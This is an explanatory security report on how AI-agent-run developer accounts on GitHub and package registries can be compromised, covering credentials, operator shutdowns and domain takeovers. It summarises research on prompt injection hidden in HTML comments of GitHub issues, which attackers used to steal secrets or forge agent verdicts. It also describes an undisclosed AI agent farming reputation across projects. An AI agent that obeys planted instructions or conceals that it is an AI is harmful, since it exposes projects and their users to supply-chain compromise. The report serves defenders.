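# How AI-operated developer accounts can be compromised: company shutdown, credential theft and infrastructure hijacking

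## AI-operated developer accounts and the access they hold

Open-source developers keep their code on hosting sites such as GitHub and publish releases through package registries, chiefly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. They use accounts on these services to report faults, propose changes, approve others' changes and upload releases. Since 2024, AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, have taken on a growing share of this work, and agents now run some accounts almost entirely by themselves.

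An AI-operated account is an account on a code host or package registry whose routine actions are chosen by an AI agent, whether or not anyone has disclosed this. The operator is the person or company that runs the agent, pays for its hosting and holds its credentials. A receiving project is a software project that accepts code, reviews or releases from the account. In practice, the line between AI-operated and human-operated accounts is blurry. A developer who asks an agent for a function, reads the result and commits it is still operating the account. But if the developer leaves the agent to work through a list of bugs overnight under the same login, the account is AI-operated during that time.

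Attackers care about such accounts because their access can be used for supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or a supplier they already trust. For example, an attacker adds a malicious change to a package, and anyone who installs the next version also gets that change.

### Four forms of account

An agent can work on GitHub, the largest code host, in four ways. The simplest is through an ordinary user account. GitHub describes user accounts as "intended for humans", and its terms of service, which took effect in April 2026, require a human to create every account. The owner can still give the login to an agent, and other users see the same kind of profile page that a person would have.

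A machine user is technically an ordinary user account, but it may perform only automated tasks. One person accepts the terms on its behalf, supplies a valid email address and is responsible for what it does, though several people may direct it. Each person may keep only one free machine account in addition to their personal account.

A GitHub App, by contrast, is an integration with its own bot identity. Nobody can sign in to that bot, because GitHub never gives it a password. An organisation's owner or a repository's administrator installs the app on chosen repositories, each of which holds one project's code and history. The app's creator decides which permissions it requests, so one app might edit code while another can only label bug reports. The app stays installed when the person who installed it leaves.

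Finally, an agent can act under a human's name. If it does so through an app the person has authorised, GitHub attributes each action to the person and shows a small badge for the app over their profile picture. The audit log also names the person as the actor and records that the request used an app's token. Such an agent can access only what the person can access, and only where the app is installed and has permission. An agent that runs on a developer's computer and uses the credentials stored there leaves no badge, because no app is involved.

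### From an issue to a published package

When someone reports a crash in a public project, an agent can propose a fix without the project granting it any access. The report is made by opening an issue, a discussion thread attached to the repository, which any account can normally do. The agent makes its own copy of the repository (a fork), changes the code there and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the original. Forking needs only the read role, the lowest of the five in GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* (read, triage, write, maintain and admin).

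Anyone can comment on a public pull request, but GitHub lets a review affect whether the change can merge only if the reviewer has the write role or higher. An AI-operated account with that role can therefore give an approval that the project's rules require. Projects usually grant the role only to accounts they have come to trust.

An account with the write role can also merge an approved pull request. Most careful projects protect their main branch, from which they build releases, with rules about approvals and tests. On GitHub, an account needs the maintain role to push directly to a protected branch, and the admin role to merge there without an approving review or to change the protection rules. Apps get their access from separate permissions for repository contents, pull requests and so on, rather than from these roles.

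After the merge, the code goes to a build pipeline, the automated system (also called CI/CD) that tests, builds and publishes it. On GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, each job receives a temporary token that expires when the job ends. The pipeline may also have access to secrets the project has stored for it, including a password-like token for the package registry. If the project has set its pipeline to publish after every merge, the agent needs no further access for its code to be published.

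The registry controls permission to upload packages, and a role on GitHub does not grant it. Anyone who has a stored publishing token can upload. Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a short-lived credential that the registry issues to a named build pipeline. On PyPI, the pipeline sends a signed statement from GitHub Actions that identifies the pipeline and the repository it is running for. If the statement matches a pipeline that the project has registered, PyPI returns a token that works for 15 minutes.

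That leaves no long-lived registry token to steal. It also ties the right to publish more closely to the right to change code and start the release pipeline, so an attacker who takes over a GitHub account with enough access may not need a registry credential.

npm now offers a further stop. GitHub, in *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), introduced a queue in which a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of the login. GitHub, which owns npm, calls this "proof of presence", and it works even for releases that come from a trusted pipeline. The approval command accepts a one-time code, though. An operator who stores the code generator beside the agent would turn the human check into one more automated step.

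### What the credentials permit and how long they last

Most of the credentials along this path are bearer tokens, secret strings that give their permissions to anyone who presents them. Others are used to obtain more tokens. When a user authorises an outside service, this creates an OAuth grant, which lets that service act on the user's account at another service until the grant expires or someone revokes it. The outside service uses the grant through an access token, which it can sometimes renew with a refresh token. The lifetimes given here come from the current documentation of GitHub, npm and PyPI.

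| Credential | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password and recovery email | Owner of the user account or machine user | Until the owner changes them | Signing in, creating tokens, changing settings |
| Classic personal access token | Operator, often as a stored secret on the agent's machine | No fixed end | Acting as the account, within broad categories |
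| Fine-grained personal access token | Operator, in the same way | Up to one year, or no expiry | Chosen actions on chosen repositories |
| OAuth app access token | The service that the user authorised | No fixed end | Acting as the user, within the granted categories |
| GitHub App user access token | The app's operator | 8 hours by default | Acting as the user, within the app's permissions |
| GitHub App refresh token | The app's operator | 6 months | Renewing the user access token |
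| GitHub App private key | The app's operator | No expiry | Requesting installation tokens |
| GitHub App installation token | The app's servers or the running agent | 1 hour | Acting as the bot where the app is installed |
| npm token with write access | Maintainer or build pipeline | 7 days by default, 90 at most | Publishing or staging chosen packages |
| Ordinary PyPI token | Maintainer or build pipeline | Until someone revokes it | Uploading to one project or to all of a user's |
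| PyPI trusted publishing token | Build pipeline, during a release | 15 minutes | Uploading to the matching project |

The tokens' short lifetimes give limited protection, because a longer-lived secret can usually be used to obtain new ones. An app's bot acts with a token that lasts an hour, but the private key that obtains those tokens never expires. GitHub allows up to 25 such keys per app, and the operator must revoke each one by hand. A thief who finds a token in a log file can use it for at most an hour, while one who steals the key can keep requesting new tokens wherever the app is installed. This is the reason for keeping the key in hardware that signs requests without releasing it. Similarly, a refresh token can be used to obtain new eight-hour user tokens. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, an app's owner can also set user tokens never to expire, though GitHub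 advises against it.

GitHub cancels personal and OAuth tokens that go unused for a year. This removes forgotten tokens but does little to protect an agent that works every day, and a thief's use presumably keeps a token active too. The rule also doesn't affect the recovery email. Anyone who controls that mailbox can request a new password, and then only a second factor, if the owner has set one up, can keep them out of the account.

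npm has tightened its tokens considerably. GitHub, in *Strengthening npm security* (2025), called long-lived tokens "a primary vector for supply chain attacks" and introduced the seven-day default and the 90-day ceiling. Unattended software cannot answer a prompt for a second factor, so npm lets a maintainer create tokens that skip it. Until the summer of 2026 a thief with one of those could create more tokens or add a maintainer to a package, and so keep control after the original token had died. GitHub, in *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), closed that path. The tokens can still publish directly, but npm's *About access tokens* gives January 2027 as the date when that ends too. After that, an automated release will need either trusted publishing or a token that can only place a version in the approval queue.

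A token's scope matters as much as its lifetime. An npm token can cover up to 50 packages or groups of packages. GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding leaked secrets, decoded a set of leaked PyPI tokens and found 2,444 scoped to a whole user and 740 restricted to particular projects by their current identifiers. A maintainer of ten packages who leaks a user-wide token exposes all ten. People who leak tokens may well be less careful than average, so the proportions may differ among tokens in general.

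### How common these accounts are

The available studies count commits (saved changes in a repository's history) and projects, not accounts. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched snapshots of World of Code, a research archive that covers more than 180 million repositories, from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. They looked for four kinds of trace: a known bot listed as a commit's author, a signature in the commit message, a tool's name added to a developer's name, and a configuration file written for a particular agent.

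The number of commits attributed to an AI agent depends heavily on which trace is used to identify them. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a search by bot identity in the October 2025 snapshot found 28,154 commits. Including signatures in commit messages raised the total to 850,157, about thirty times as many. Most of the additional commits carry another author's identity, typically that of the developer who was using the agent.

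GitHub Copilot's autonomous agent was larger still, with 1,127,201 commits in 85,739 projects. Dependabot, an older bot that updates the packages a project relies on, had 475,379. In the latest snapshot, covering December 2025 to April 2026, Khosravani and Mockus found 315,426 projects with at least one commit attributed to an agent. In those projects, agents' share of activity, excluding conventional bots, rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March.

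Counting accounts would be a poor way to measure exposure. Devin, an agent from Cognition, commits under a single bot identity, which appeared in 7,050 projects in the October 2025 snapshot. One operator's credentials may therefore give access to thousands of projects, within the permissions each has granted.

All these figures are best read as minimums, because a search can find only agents that leave traces. In the December 2024 snapshot, the AI code editor Cursor had left configuration files in 28,909 projects but no identifiable commits. Merging can also erase traces. Many projects squash a pull request, replacing its commits with a single new one, which can remove the credit to the agent. OpenAI's Codex opened 814,522 pull requests in a separate dataset, yet the census found only 843 of its commits. All four searches miss an agent that works under its user's name, signs nothing and adds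 no configuration file, and the number of such agents cannot be estimated from the number found.

False matches, on the other hand, inflate the count. When Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand, 75% of the message-signature matches from October 2025 were correct, as were 90.5% of those from April 2026. The 25% error rate in the October sample is significant, but it is small compared with the thirtyfold gap between methods.

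Agents have also begun to take part in security fixes, where a bad change can do particular harm. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, collected the 35,774 vulnerability advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026 and checked the commits linked in each one for signs of an agent. They counted 469 advisories, across 189 repositories, as showing agent involvement. In 448 of these, a cited commit credited an agent; in the other 21, it only added an agent's instruction or configuration file. Slightly more than half of the 469 concerned flaws of high or critical severity, a similar proportion to other advisories from the same months. The share of reviewed advisories showing agent involvement rose from 0.05% in 2024 to between 6.4% and 9.9% a month from July to September 2026.

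Only four of the 448 listed a known bot as author or committer, while 447 had a credit in the commit message. The true number with a bot as author or committer is probably higher than four, since the list of known bots had none for Claude, which accounts for 306 of the 448. Even so, a project that watched only for bot accounts would have missed nearly all of this work.

Segal and colleagues also call their corpus a lower bound on visible attribution and note that Git, the system that records commits, does not authenticate the names in them. A contributor can therefore credit an agent that did nothing or leave out one that wrote the whole patch. Credits can also be misread by accident. The researchers had to discard 29 advisories because the "Devin" credited in the commits was a person.

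## How such accounts gain trust and who can act through them

Open-source projects grant access gradually. A maintainer reads a newcomer's first pull request closely because the account has no history with the project. After several good changes, the maintainer reviews the contributor's work more quickly, starts asking them to review other people's work, and may give them the triage or write role. GitHub shows part of this history in a label on each comment, which distinguishes a project's owners, members and collaborators from past contributors and newcomers.

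An account keeps its merged changes, reviews and write role even if control passes to somebody else. GitHub checks that whoever signs in has the right password or token, but it cannot verify that this is the person who earned that history.

It is unclear whose history an AI-operated account shows. *ARMS* (2025) proposes reputation scores for open source, and the party it evaluates may be a human, an autonomous coding agent, or a human and an agent together, when the agent acts for a particular operator. Most AI-operated accounts are best thought of as such a pair, and either member can change without the profile page showing it. The operator can switch to another model, rewrite the agent's instructions or replace the staff who supervise it.

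An open-source project that gives a company's agent the write role also relies on two kinds of trust. According to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), participants at a government meeting on software supply chains said that users of proprietary software must trust the vendor, while users of open source trust the code and the process that delivered it. Anyone can still inspect the project's code, but its process now depends partly on how the company protects its keys, and the project cannot inspect the company.

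Contribution counts are easy to inflate, too. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that runs on users' own devices, gave contributors badges for merged pull requests. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the maintainer Vincent Koc recalls people copying others' pull requests to get more merges. The team now gives more weight to evidence of work, such as screenshots of tests and transcripts of the contributor's conversation with the agent.

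### xz-utils and Kai Gritun

The best-known abuse of this kind of trust began before today's coding agents existed. It targeted xz-utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include and that Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch. From April 2022, one or more people using other names, probably invented for the purpose, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could merge changes directly, and published a first release in March 2023.

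Jia Tan also gained access to the project's bug reports and control of its website. In February 2024 Jia Tan hid a backdoor among the test files and published a release that activated it. The backdoor let the attacker run commands on affected systems without logging in. One necessary piece was in the release archive but not in the public repository, so the attacker needed permission to publish releases as well as to merge code. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor on 28 March 2024, after it had reached pre-release versions of Debian and Fedora.

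Kai Gritun's GitHub profile dates from 1 February 2026. Gooding counted 103 pull requests to 95 repositories within two weeks in *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, a post for the security company Socket. Maintainers merged several of them into major projects, including the development tool Nx and a widely used plugin for the code checker ESLint. CSO Online (2026) counted 23 accepted commits in 22 projects, almost a quarter of the repositories. It also listed Cloudflare's software development kit among the projects that had accepted a commit or were considering one.

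Kai Gritun was an AI agent, but its profile did not disclose this. The agent revealed it in an email to Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB. It described itself as autonomous, cited at least six merged pull requests on OpenClaw and offered to work on open issues, adding "Happy to start small to prove quality." The account also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw. Disclosure rules might not have helped. They depend on operators being honest, as LinuxSecurity noted after an incident at Fedora, which already had such rules.

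Nobody found anything malicious in Kai Gritun's contributions. They passed human review, and Socket acknowledged that they had improved the projects. Socket was concerned about "reputation farming", which means deliberately accumulating activity to make an account look trustworthy. It argued that an attacker could now build in weeks the kind of reputation that had taken Jia Tan years.

Kai Gritun got patches merged, but neither Gooding nor CSO Online reports any project giving the account a role. Jia Tan had four patches merged by April 2022 but still needed eight more months and a pressure campaign to get merge rights. Kai Gritun's case shows that an agent can quickly build the early part of a track record in many projects at once, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast an agent could win the trust of one tired maintainer.

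Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* goes further than Socket in predicting that language models will run the fake supporters too. Some readers replied that models could not write good enough code or keep up a persona for years. The first objection is weaker now that models write better code. Another reader pointed out that anyone with the budget for such an operation could already hire people to do it, which still seems right. Automation probably matters most for attackers who could not afford to pay someone for two years of work like Jia Tan's.

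### The threat model

An attacker who controls an AI-operated account gets every role and permission that projects have given it, possibly including access to private code. The agent's machine often holds further secrets, such as keys to cloud services. The account's history also makes it easier for the attacker to request more access.

The profile page shows one name, but many parties can act under it:

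- the operator's staff, if they can read the stored credentials or change the agent's instructions
- the agent itself, within its permissions
- the company that supplies the model, and any service that relays the model's replies, because an altered reply can become an altered action
- the hosting company, and any other program on the agent's machine that can read its secrets
- whoever controls the recovery mailbox or its domain
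- outside services that hold an OAuth grant
- the code host, which administers the account
- anyone who can write text that the agent will read.

An AI-operated developer account depends on a mailbox, a computer and some OAuth grants, as a human developer's account does. But the AI agent also fetches each decision from a remote service, and an issue report can make it run commands, which doesn't normally happen with a person. Five kinds of adversary can exploit these routes into the account.

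| Adversary | Starting point | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | A copied password, token or key | Act as the account from another machine |
| Buyer of a defunct firm's assets | Its domain, mailbox, servers or the whole business | Reset passwords or simply keep running the agent |
| Insider | A job at the operator or one of its suppliers | Use or copy access that the job already provides |
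| Host or authority with physical control | The machine, or the legal power to seize it | Read its memory and disks, or change what it runs |
| Planter of text | An ordinary GitHub account | Try to steer the agent through an issue or comment |

The table's entries for the buyer, the insider and the host are based on reasoning about their positions, not on a count of attacks on AI-operated accounts. For example, someone who bought a lapsed domain would get the recovery mailbox without stealing anything.

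In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text planted in HTML comments, which GitHub does not display but an agent usually receives. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen of the attacks tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to use the agent for some other job, and eight tried to forge its verdict. Twenty-four of the 43 addressed an agent that the project itself ran, usually one that sorted new issues. In nine of the 43 attacks, the attacker named the agent's real tools or output fields, evidently after reading the project's configuration.

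Account age would have been a poor way to screen out attackers. Among the attackers' accounts that still existed, the median age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years, and only two attacks came from accounts less than a month old. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use for tests, but Nakibly and Babo kept them in the total because such services can also receive real secrets.

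When researchers replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing the hidden comments beforehand stopped all the attacks. The search did not cover instructions in visible text, so the total number of attempts must be higher.

Nakibly and Babo also found projects whose own agents coordinate through hidden comments, or markers. In ten projects, 47 of these markers recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker. This could work as an attack if the receiving software does not check who wrote the marker, but the researchers did not test that. They saw no attack that copied a project's real markers.

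### An attack tree and its arithmetic

An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it. Here the goal is to get malicious code to a project's users through an AI-operated account. The attacker needs both A and B, but any one item under each is enough.

- **A. Control what the account does**
  - Steal a credential.
  - Acquire the mailbox, domain or business behind the account.
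  - Misuse access from inside the operator or a supplier.
  - Take over the machine or the connection to the model.
  - Plant text that the agent obeys.
- **B. Get the change past the project**
  - Use a role that lets the account merge or publish alone.
  - Use the account's approval to admit a change from a second account.
  - Persuade a human reviewer to accept the change.

Datadog lists large diffs, obfuscated code and invisible characters among the ways attackers have hidden malicious changes from maintainers.

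Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five routes under A has a 2% chance of succeeding in a given year. No one has measured the real chances. If the routes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.98^5, or about 90.4%, which leaves about a 9.6% chance of losing control of the account. If the project's checks stopped half of the resulting attacks, the chance of malicious code reaching users would be about 4.8%.

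The routes are unlikely to be independent, however. An operator that runs out of money may lose its security staff, let its domain lapse and sell its servers within a few months. Suppose such a shared event has a 1% yearly chance and opens all five routes, while each route's total chance of opening stays at 2% a year. The yearly chance that at least one route opens is then 1 − 0.99 × (0.98/0.99)^5, or about 5.9%. If all five always opened together, it would be 2%.

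A shared cause can therefore make the headline figure look better while raising the chance that all five routes open in the same year from about one in 300 million to about one in 100. A project that planned to recover from a token theft through the operator's mailbox would lose the mailbox too. The shared 1% also remains as long as any route is open. If the original 2% estimates left out the shared event, including it would raise the total to about 10.5%.

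Sharing an operator has a similar effect across projects. Suppose 1,000 projects each use an agent from a different operator, and each operator has an independent 9.6% chance of being compromised in a given year. On average, 96 projects would lose control of an agent's account each year, and the number would usually fall between 78 and 115. If all 1,000 use the same operator, the average is still 96, but nothing happens in most years, and in about one year in ten all 1,000 are exposed at once. They then all need the operator's help in the same week, and no earlier victim has warned the others.

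This is a simplified worst case, because a thief may get only a token for a single installation. The 2% would also change with the operator's size. Attackers put more effort into larger targets, but large operators can afford better security, and it is hard to say which effect is stronger.

The concentration is real, though, and extends beyond Devin's shared bot identity. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) attributes about 4.1 million reviews to 12 AI products. Several of these, including CodeRabbit and Devin, use logins that the vendor controls.

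Many separate accounts may belong to far fewer people. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had about 88 agents for each of its roughly 17,000 human owners, according to figures from the security company Wiz cited in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026).

### Are these accounts really different?

People who consider AI-operated accounts a special risk usually argue that the accounts are active at all hours, that they read untrusted text, that nobody notices odd logins, and that others can reproduce the accounts' style. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

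An agent can work through the night, so activity at 3 a.m. should be a weaker warning sign than it would be for a person. This is an inference, and the available measurements mostly cover people using AI tools. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports that 37.2% of commits containing AI-involved code fell outside working hours, compared with 35.8% of other commits, with no consistent difference at weekends.

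Human accounts are also becoming less regular. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), activity far from a developer's usual hours rose from 7% to 11% of events after the developer adopted AI. Conventional bots are easier to recognise. *Patterns of Bot Participation and Emotional Influence in Open-Source Development* (2026) reports a median response time of 34.6 minutes for them, compared with 16.2 hours for humans. Khosravani and Mockus note that these bots also tend to keep predictable schedules, touch few kinds of file and post template messages, while AI agents write varied code under human-like identities. A change in behaviour should therefore be easier to spot in a dependency updater than in a general coding agent.

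The point about untrusted text has the best support, because Nakibly and Babo measured both the attempts and, for one model, some successes. People can also fall for a misleading bug report, but they cannot obey an instruction that GitHub never displays. Most conventional bots read outside text too, but they follow fixed rules, so instructions written in that text normally have no effect.

The claim about odd logins is plausible but untested. A developer may notice an email about a sign-in from another country, while an agent's mailbox may have no regular reader. But an agent normally connects from a small set of known machines, so its operator could set up an automatic alert more easily than a developer who travels. Much depends on whether the operator has set one up.

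A patch's style can help expose an impersonator because a particular person's habits are hard to copy. In *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, Ravich and Fire (2026) trained a model on more than 20 years of Linux kernel changes to judge whether a patch fits its supposed author. It scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a retrospective test on a 2021 attack on the PHP programming language, it placed both forged commits within roughly the top 1% of the maintainers' review queue.

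An agent's habits come largely from the product rather than from its operator. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) told five coding agents apart with a weighted F1 score of 0.96, where 1 would mean no errors. Nearly all of the signal came from how the agents described their changes, and little came from the code. This method could reveal an impostor who used a different product, but it would be much less useful against one who rented the same product. None of these studies tested whether two operators of one agent can be told apart. Custom instructions may leave some trace, but a thief who takes over the machine gets the instructions too.

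Agents are harder to detect once they stop signing their work. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on commits with the signatures removed, and the best one run on the full test set was right about only a third of the commits it flagged. An agent's style can also change for innocent reasons. One detector's score for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months as fewer of Copilot's commits carried a standard merge template. An ordinary product update might therefore trigger an alarm meant to catch impostors.

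A sceptic could argue that these are ordinary account security problems. Thieves, insiders and abandoned mailboxes threaten human accounts too, and the xz-utils attacker needed no AI agent. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) describes an industry meeting where one participant assumed possible malicious intent in every commit, and others agreed. A project that fully applied this assumption would treat every change the same way, whether a person or an AI agent sent it.

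The sceptic is right about most of the attack tree, and the familiar remedies apply: second factors, short-lived tokens, narrow permissions and independent review. But treating every commit as hostile takes reviewers' time, and individual contributors to OpenClaw opened hundreds of pull requests. Login security also doesn't stop planted text, because an agent that follows the text acts with its own valid credentials. Nor can a project's own account security do much about concentration, since a project that protects every login it controls may still be exposed if an operator serving a thousand other projects loses a single key.

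## When the operating company closes, is sold or loses its domain

An operator that goes out of business can lose control of an AI-operated account without anyone attacking it. When the agent stops opening pull requests, customers may well assume that its access has ended too. But the domain, the mailbox, the account on the code host and the permissions that customers granted all end at different times, and some have no end date. Somebody else may be able to take over whatever is left.

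### Four ways for an operator to disappear

A company may close abruptly when the money runs out, and the staff leave before anyone has cleaned up. It may also sell its assets to a buyer who takes the product, or only its name and domain, and may keep running it. Sometimes a larger company hires the team and ends the product. An operator can also gradually become inactive, for example when a founder takes another job and leaves a service or repository online with nobody watching it.

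The table shows the likely course of each event, inferred from how these services work rather than from a survey of failed companies.

| | Abrupt closure | Sale of assets | Staff hired, product ended | Slow neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Lapses at the next unpaid renewal | Passes to the buyer | Stays with the old company or the new employer | Lapses when a payment card expires |
| Email | Stops when the mail provider goes unpaid | Passes with the domain | Closes, or forwards to someone | Works, but nobody reads it |
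| Code-host account | Stays open | Buyer receives the login | Stays open, perhaps under a former employee | Stays open |
| App registration | Stays, with working keys | Seller transfers it | Stays until someone deletes it | Stays, with working keys |
| Cloud account | Provider suspends it for unpaid bills | Passes if the provider's terms allow | Someone shuts it down, if they remember | Runs while payments continue |
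| Customers' OAuth grants | Remain until expiry or revocation | Remain, and the buyer may be able to use them | Remain until expiry or revocation | Remain until expiry or revocation |

When a company fails, an administrator or trustee usually takes control of its property and may lawfully sell it to pay creditors, though insolvency law differs between countries. That property can include the domain, the source code and any servers the company owned, along with the data on their disks. Anyone may normally register a lapsed domain once it has been released, but using it to enter someone else's account is a crime in many countries. Similarly, a former employee who kept a copy of a key has no right to use it now just because they once held it lawfully.

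The legal position of accounts is less clear. The person responsible for a machine user on GitHub may have left the company before the sale. Cloud providers set their own terms on whether a customer can transfer an account. Customers' OAuth grants are hardly the company's property, since the customers gave them and can withdraw them, but in practice whoever controls the app can use them.

The owner of a GitHub app, or someone the owner has made an app manager, can easily transfer its registration to another account from a settings page. GitHub's instructions are to type the new owner's name, select the right account and confirm, with no step for telling the customers who installed the app. GitHub mentions automatic uninstallation only for some transfers of private apps, so a public app's installations presumably carry over to the new owner.

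The best-known harmful sale of this kind, that of Polyfill, did not involve AI. Polyfill was a free service that supplied JavaScript to help websites work in older browsers. In February 2024 a Chinese company, Funnull, bought the polyfill.io domain and the project's GitHub account. That June, when more than 100,000 sites used the domain, the security company Sansec reported that it was sending malware to some of their mobile visitors. The sites' owners had changed nothing, but their pages loaded whatever the domain supplied.

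Buying an AI-operated account with merge rights would be similar to buying Polyfill. The main difference is that Polyfill's scripts went straight to visitors' browsers, while a project may still review or test an agent's code before releasing it.

### What AI companies have told their customers

Codegen sold an AI agent that turned written tasks into pull requests. ClickUp, which makes project-management software, bought the company in late 2025 and took on its technology and chief executive. Codegen says the separate service ended on 9 January 2026, though ClickUp had announced 16 January. ClickUp promised a guide to moving to other coding agents, and Codegen later offered customers six free months of ClickUp and help with missing refunds.

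Neither announcement mentions removing Codegen's access to customers' repositories, though the migration guide may have covered it. Codegen still had a blog and a support address on its domain in April 2026, so nobody else could simply register it.

Clockwise, an AI calendar assistant, is a clearer case of a team moving without its product. The staff joined Salesforce, and the service ended on 27 March 2026. Clockwise's *Our Next Chapter* covered refunds, calendar events and a recommended replacement. The company promised to delete customers' data soon after the shutdown and not to transfer it to Salesforce, but said it would not confirm the deletion. It gave no advice about revoking the access customers had granted.

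Three months later, several of the 21 organisations covered by Material Security's *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026) still had active Clockwise grants, including permission to read and change calendars and email. The report examines 22,332 apps that these organisations, all customers of the security company, had connected to Google Workspace, Google's workplace suite. Of these apps, 47.2% had no recorded use in 90 days. The report also counts 1,064 apps with past users but no current ones, 463 of which held permissions that Google classes as sensitive or restricted.

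The Clockwise finding is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, because an active grant means only that Google would still accept Clockwise's tokens. If Clockwise deleted the tokens along with the other customer data, nobody can use them. Customers can't check this, so revoking the grant is safer. Material sells a tool for cleaning up such grants, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the counts are plausible.

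In 2022 attackers stole OAuth tokens that GitHub had issued to two developer services, Heroku and Travis CI. They used the tokens to list the organisations of most affected users and then selected targets, according to GitHub's *Security alert* (2022). Someone who bought a bankrupt vendor's disks could do the same if the tokens on them were readable and still valid.

Plandex was much smaller. Its solo founder announced in October 2025 that the company would wind down because he had taken a full-time job elsewhere. The company stopped new sign-ups at once, kept the cloud service running for existing customers until 7 November and left the open-source project on GitHub (Plandex, 2025). The paid service ended in an orderly way, but the repository is more likely to be slowly neglected now that its founder works elsewhere.

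Google did better when it announced the end of its consumer AI reviewer for GitHub. *Sunset of the Consumer version of Gemini Code Assist on GitHub* gives 18 June 2026 as the end of new installations and 17 July as the end of reviews. It also links to instructions for uninstalling the app, which Codegen and Clockwise left out of their announcements.

Neither these announcements nor Material's study reports a hijack following the closure of an AI coding company. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies write closing notices before most such hijacks could happen, and a company with no staff is unlikely to publish an incident report.

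### How a new domain owner inherits old logins

A domain usually becomes available for anyone to register 35 to 80 days after it expires. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes the sequence. The owner first has up to 45 days to renew at the normal price, then 30 days to redeem the domain for a fee of $70 to $200 or more. The domain is released five days later.

The domain's new owner can set up a mail server and receive anything sent to the old addresses, including password-reset links. In January 2025 Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security, a company that makes tools for finding leaked secrets, publicised a second way into accounts, the "Sign in with Google" button. In *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*, he describes buying a failed startup's domain and using it to log in to former employees' accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion, Zoom and HR systems.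 He could not read the employees' old email, but the HR systems held tax documents and social security numbers.

When somebody uses the button, Google sends the service a signed statement with several claims about that person. Three of them matter here:

- *email* is the person's address
- *hd*, short for hosted domain, is the domain of their organisation
- *sub*, short for subject, is an identifier that Google assigns to the account itself.

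A service might use *hd* to let anyone at example.com into the company's workspace, and *email* to choose which account to open. Both claims depend entirely on the domain name. Suppose Alice worked at example.com until it closed. A stranger who buys the domain, opens a new Google Workspace for it and creates Alice's old address will get the same *hd* and *email*. Google's signature on them is genuine, so checking it won't reveal that the user isn't Alice.

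The stranger's *sub* should be different, because their Google account is new. Google's developer reference describes the *sub* as unique among all Google accounts, never reused and never changed. A service that had stored Alice's *sub* could therefore detect that this was a different account with the same address.

Ayrey says services distrust *sub* because it sometimes changes for legitimate users. A staff engineer at a major technology company told him this happened in about 0.04% of Google logins, which meant "hundreds of users last week". A service that rejected every mismatch would lock those users out.

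Google disputes this. Its representative told SecurityWeek that the company had no evidence of *sub* values changing or being duplicated (*Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes*). The 0.04% figure comes from one unnamed engineer, and outsiders cannot check it.

Both sides could be partly right. If a company deletes an employee's Google account and later creates another with the same address, the person is the same but the *sub* is new. To the service, this looks the same as a hostile domain purchase. The service could ask for a second proof of identity, which would be less harsh than refusing the login and safer than ignoring the change. At a rate of 0.04%, it would need to do so for one login in 2,500. Ayrey's conclusion that services cannot protect themselves until Google changes its claims therefore seems too strong.

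Ayrey asked Google to add two claims, a permanent identifier for each user and another for each workspace. Google says the *sub* claim already provides the first. The Hacker News' *Google OAuth Vulnerability* (2025) notes that Microsoft's login system also provides a fixed user identifier.

Many services let anyone with an address at the right domain join a company's workspace and see its members. The stranger can join as an invented employee, and *sub* cannot prevent this because the service has no stored *sub* for that employee to compare. The stranger can then use the real names in the member list to recreate those people's addresses and try them at other services. A workspace identifier that changed when a new owner opened a new workspace would stop the stranger from joining.

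Google closed Ayrey's report in October 2024 as something it would not fix, then reopened it that December, after a conference had accepted Ayrey's talk. It paid a $1,337 reward, and Ayrey understood that a fix was coming. Google later told SecurityWeek that no fix was necessary. It did change its documentation, which now warns developers against identifying users by email address and tells them always to use *sub*. Google's reference still recommended *sub* in July 2026. Google also advises companies to close their accounts with outside services when they shut down, which is sensible but depends on a failing company's staff having time to do it.

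### How many accounts are at risk?

Ayrey searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and found more than 100,000 domains of failed startups available to buy. The estimate of the total exposure is a simple multiplication:

100,000 domains × 10 employees × 10 services = 10,000,000 accounts

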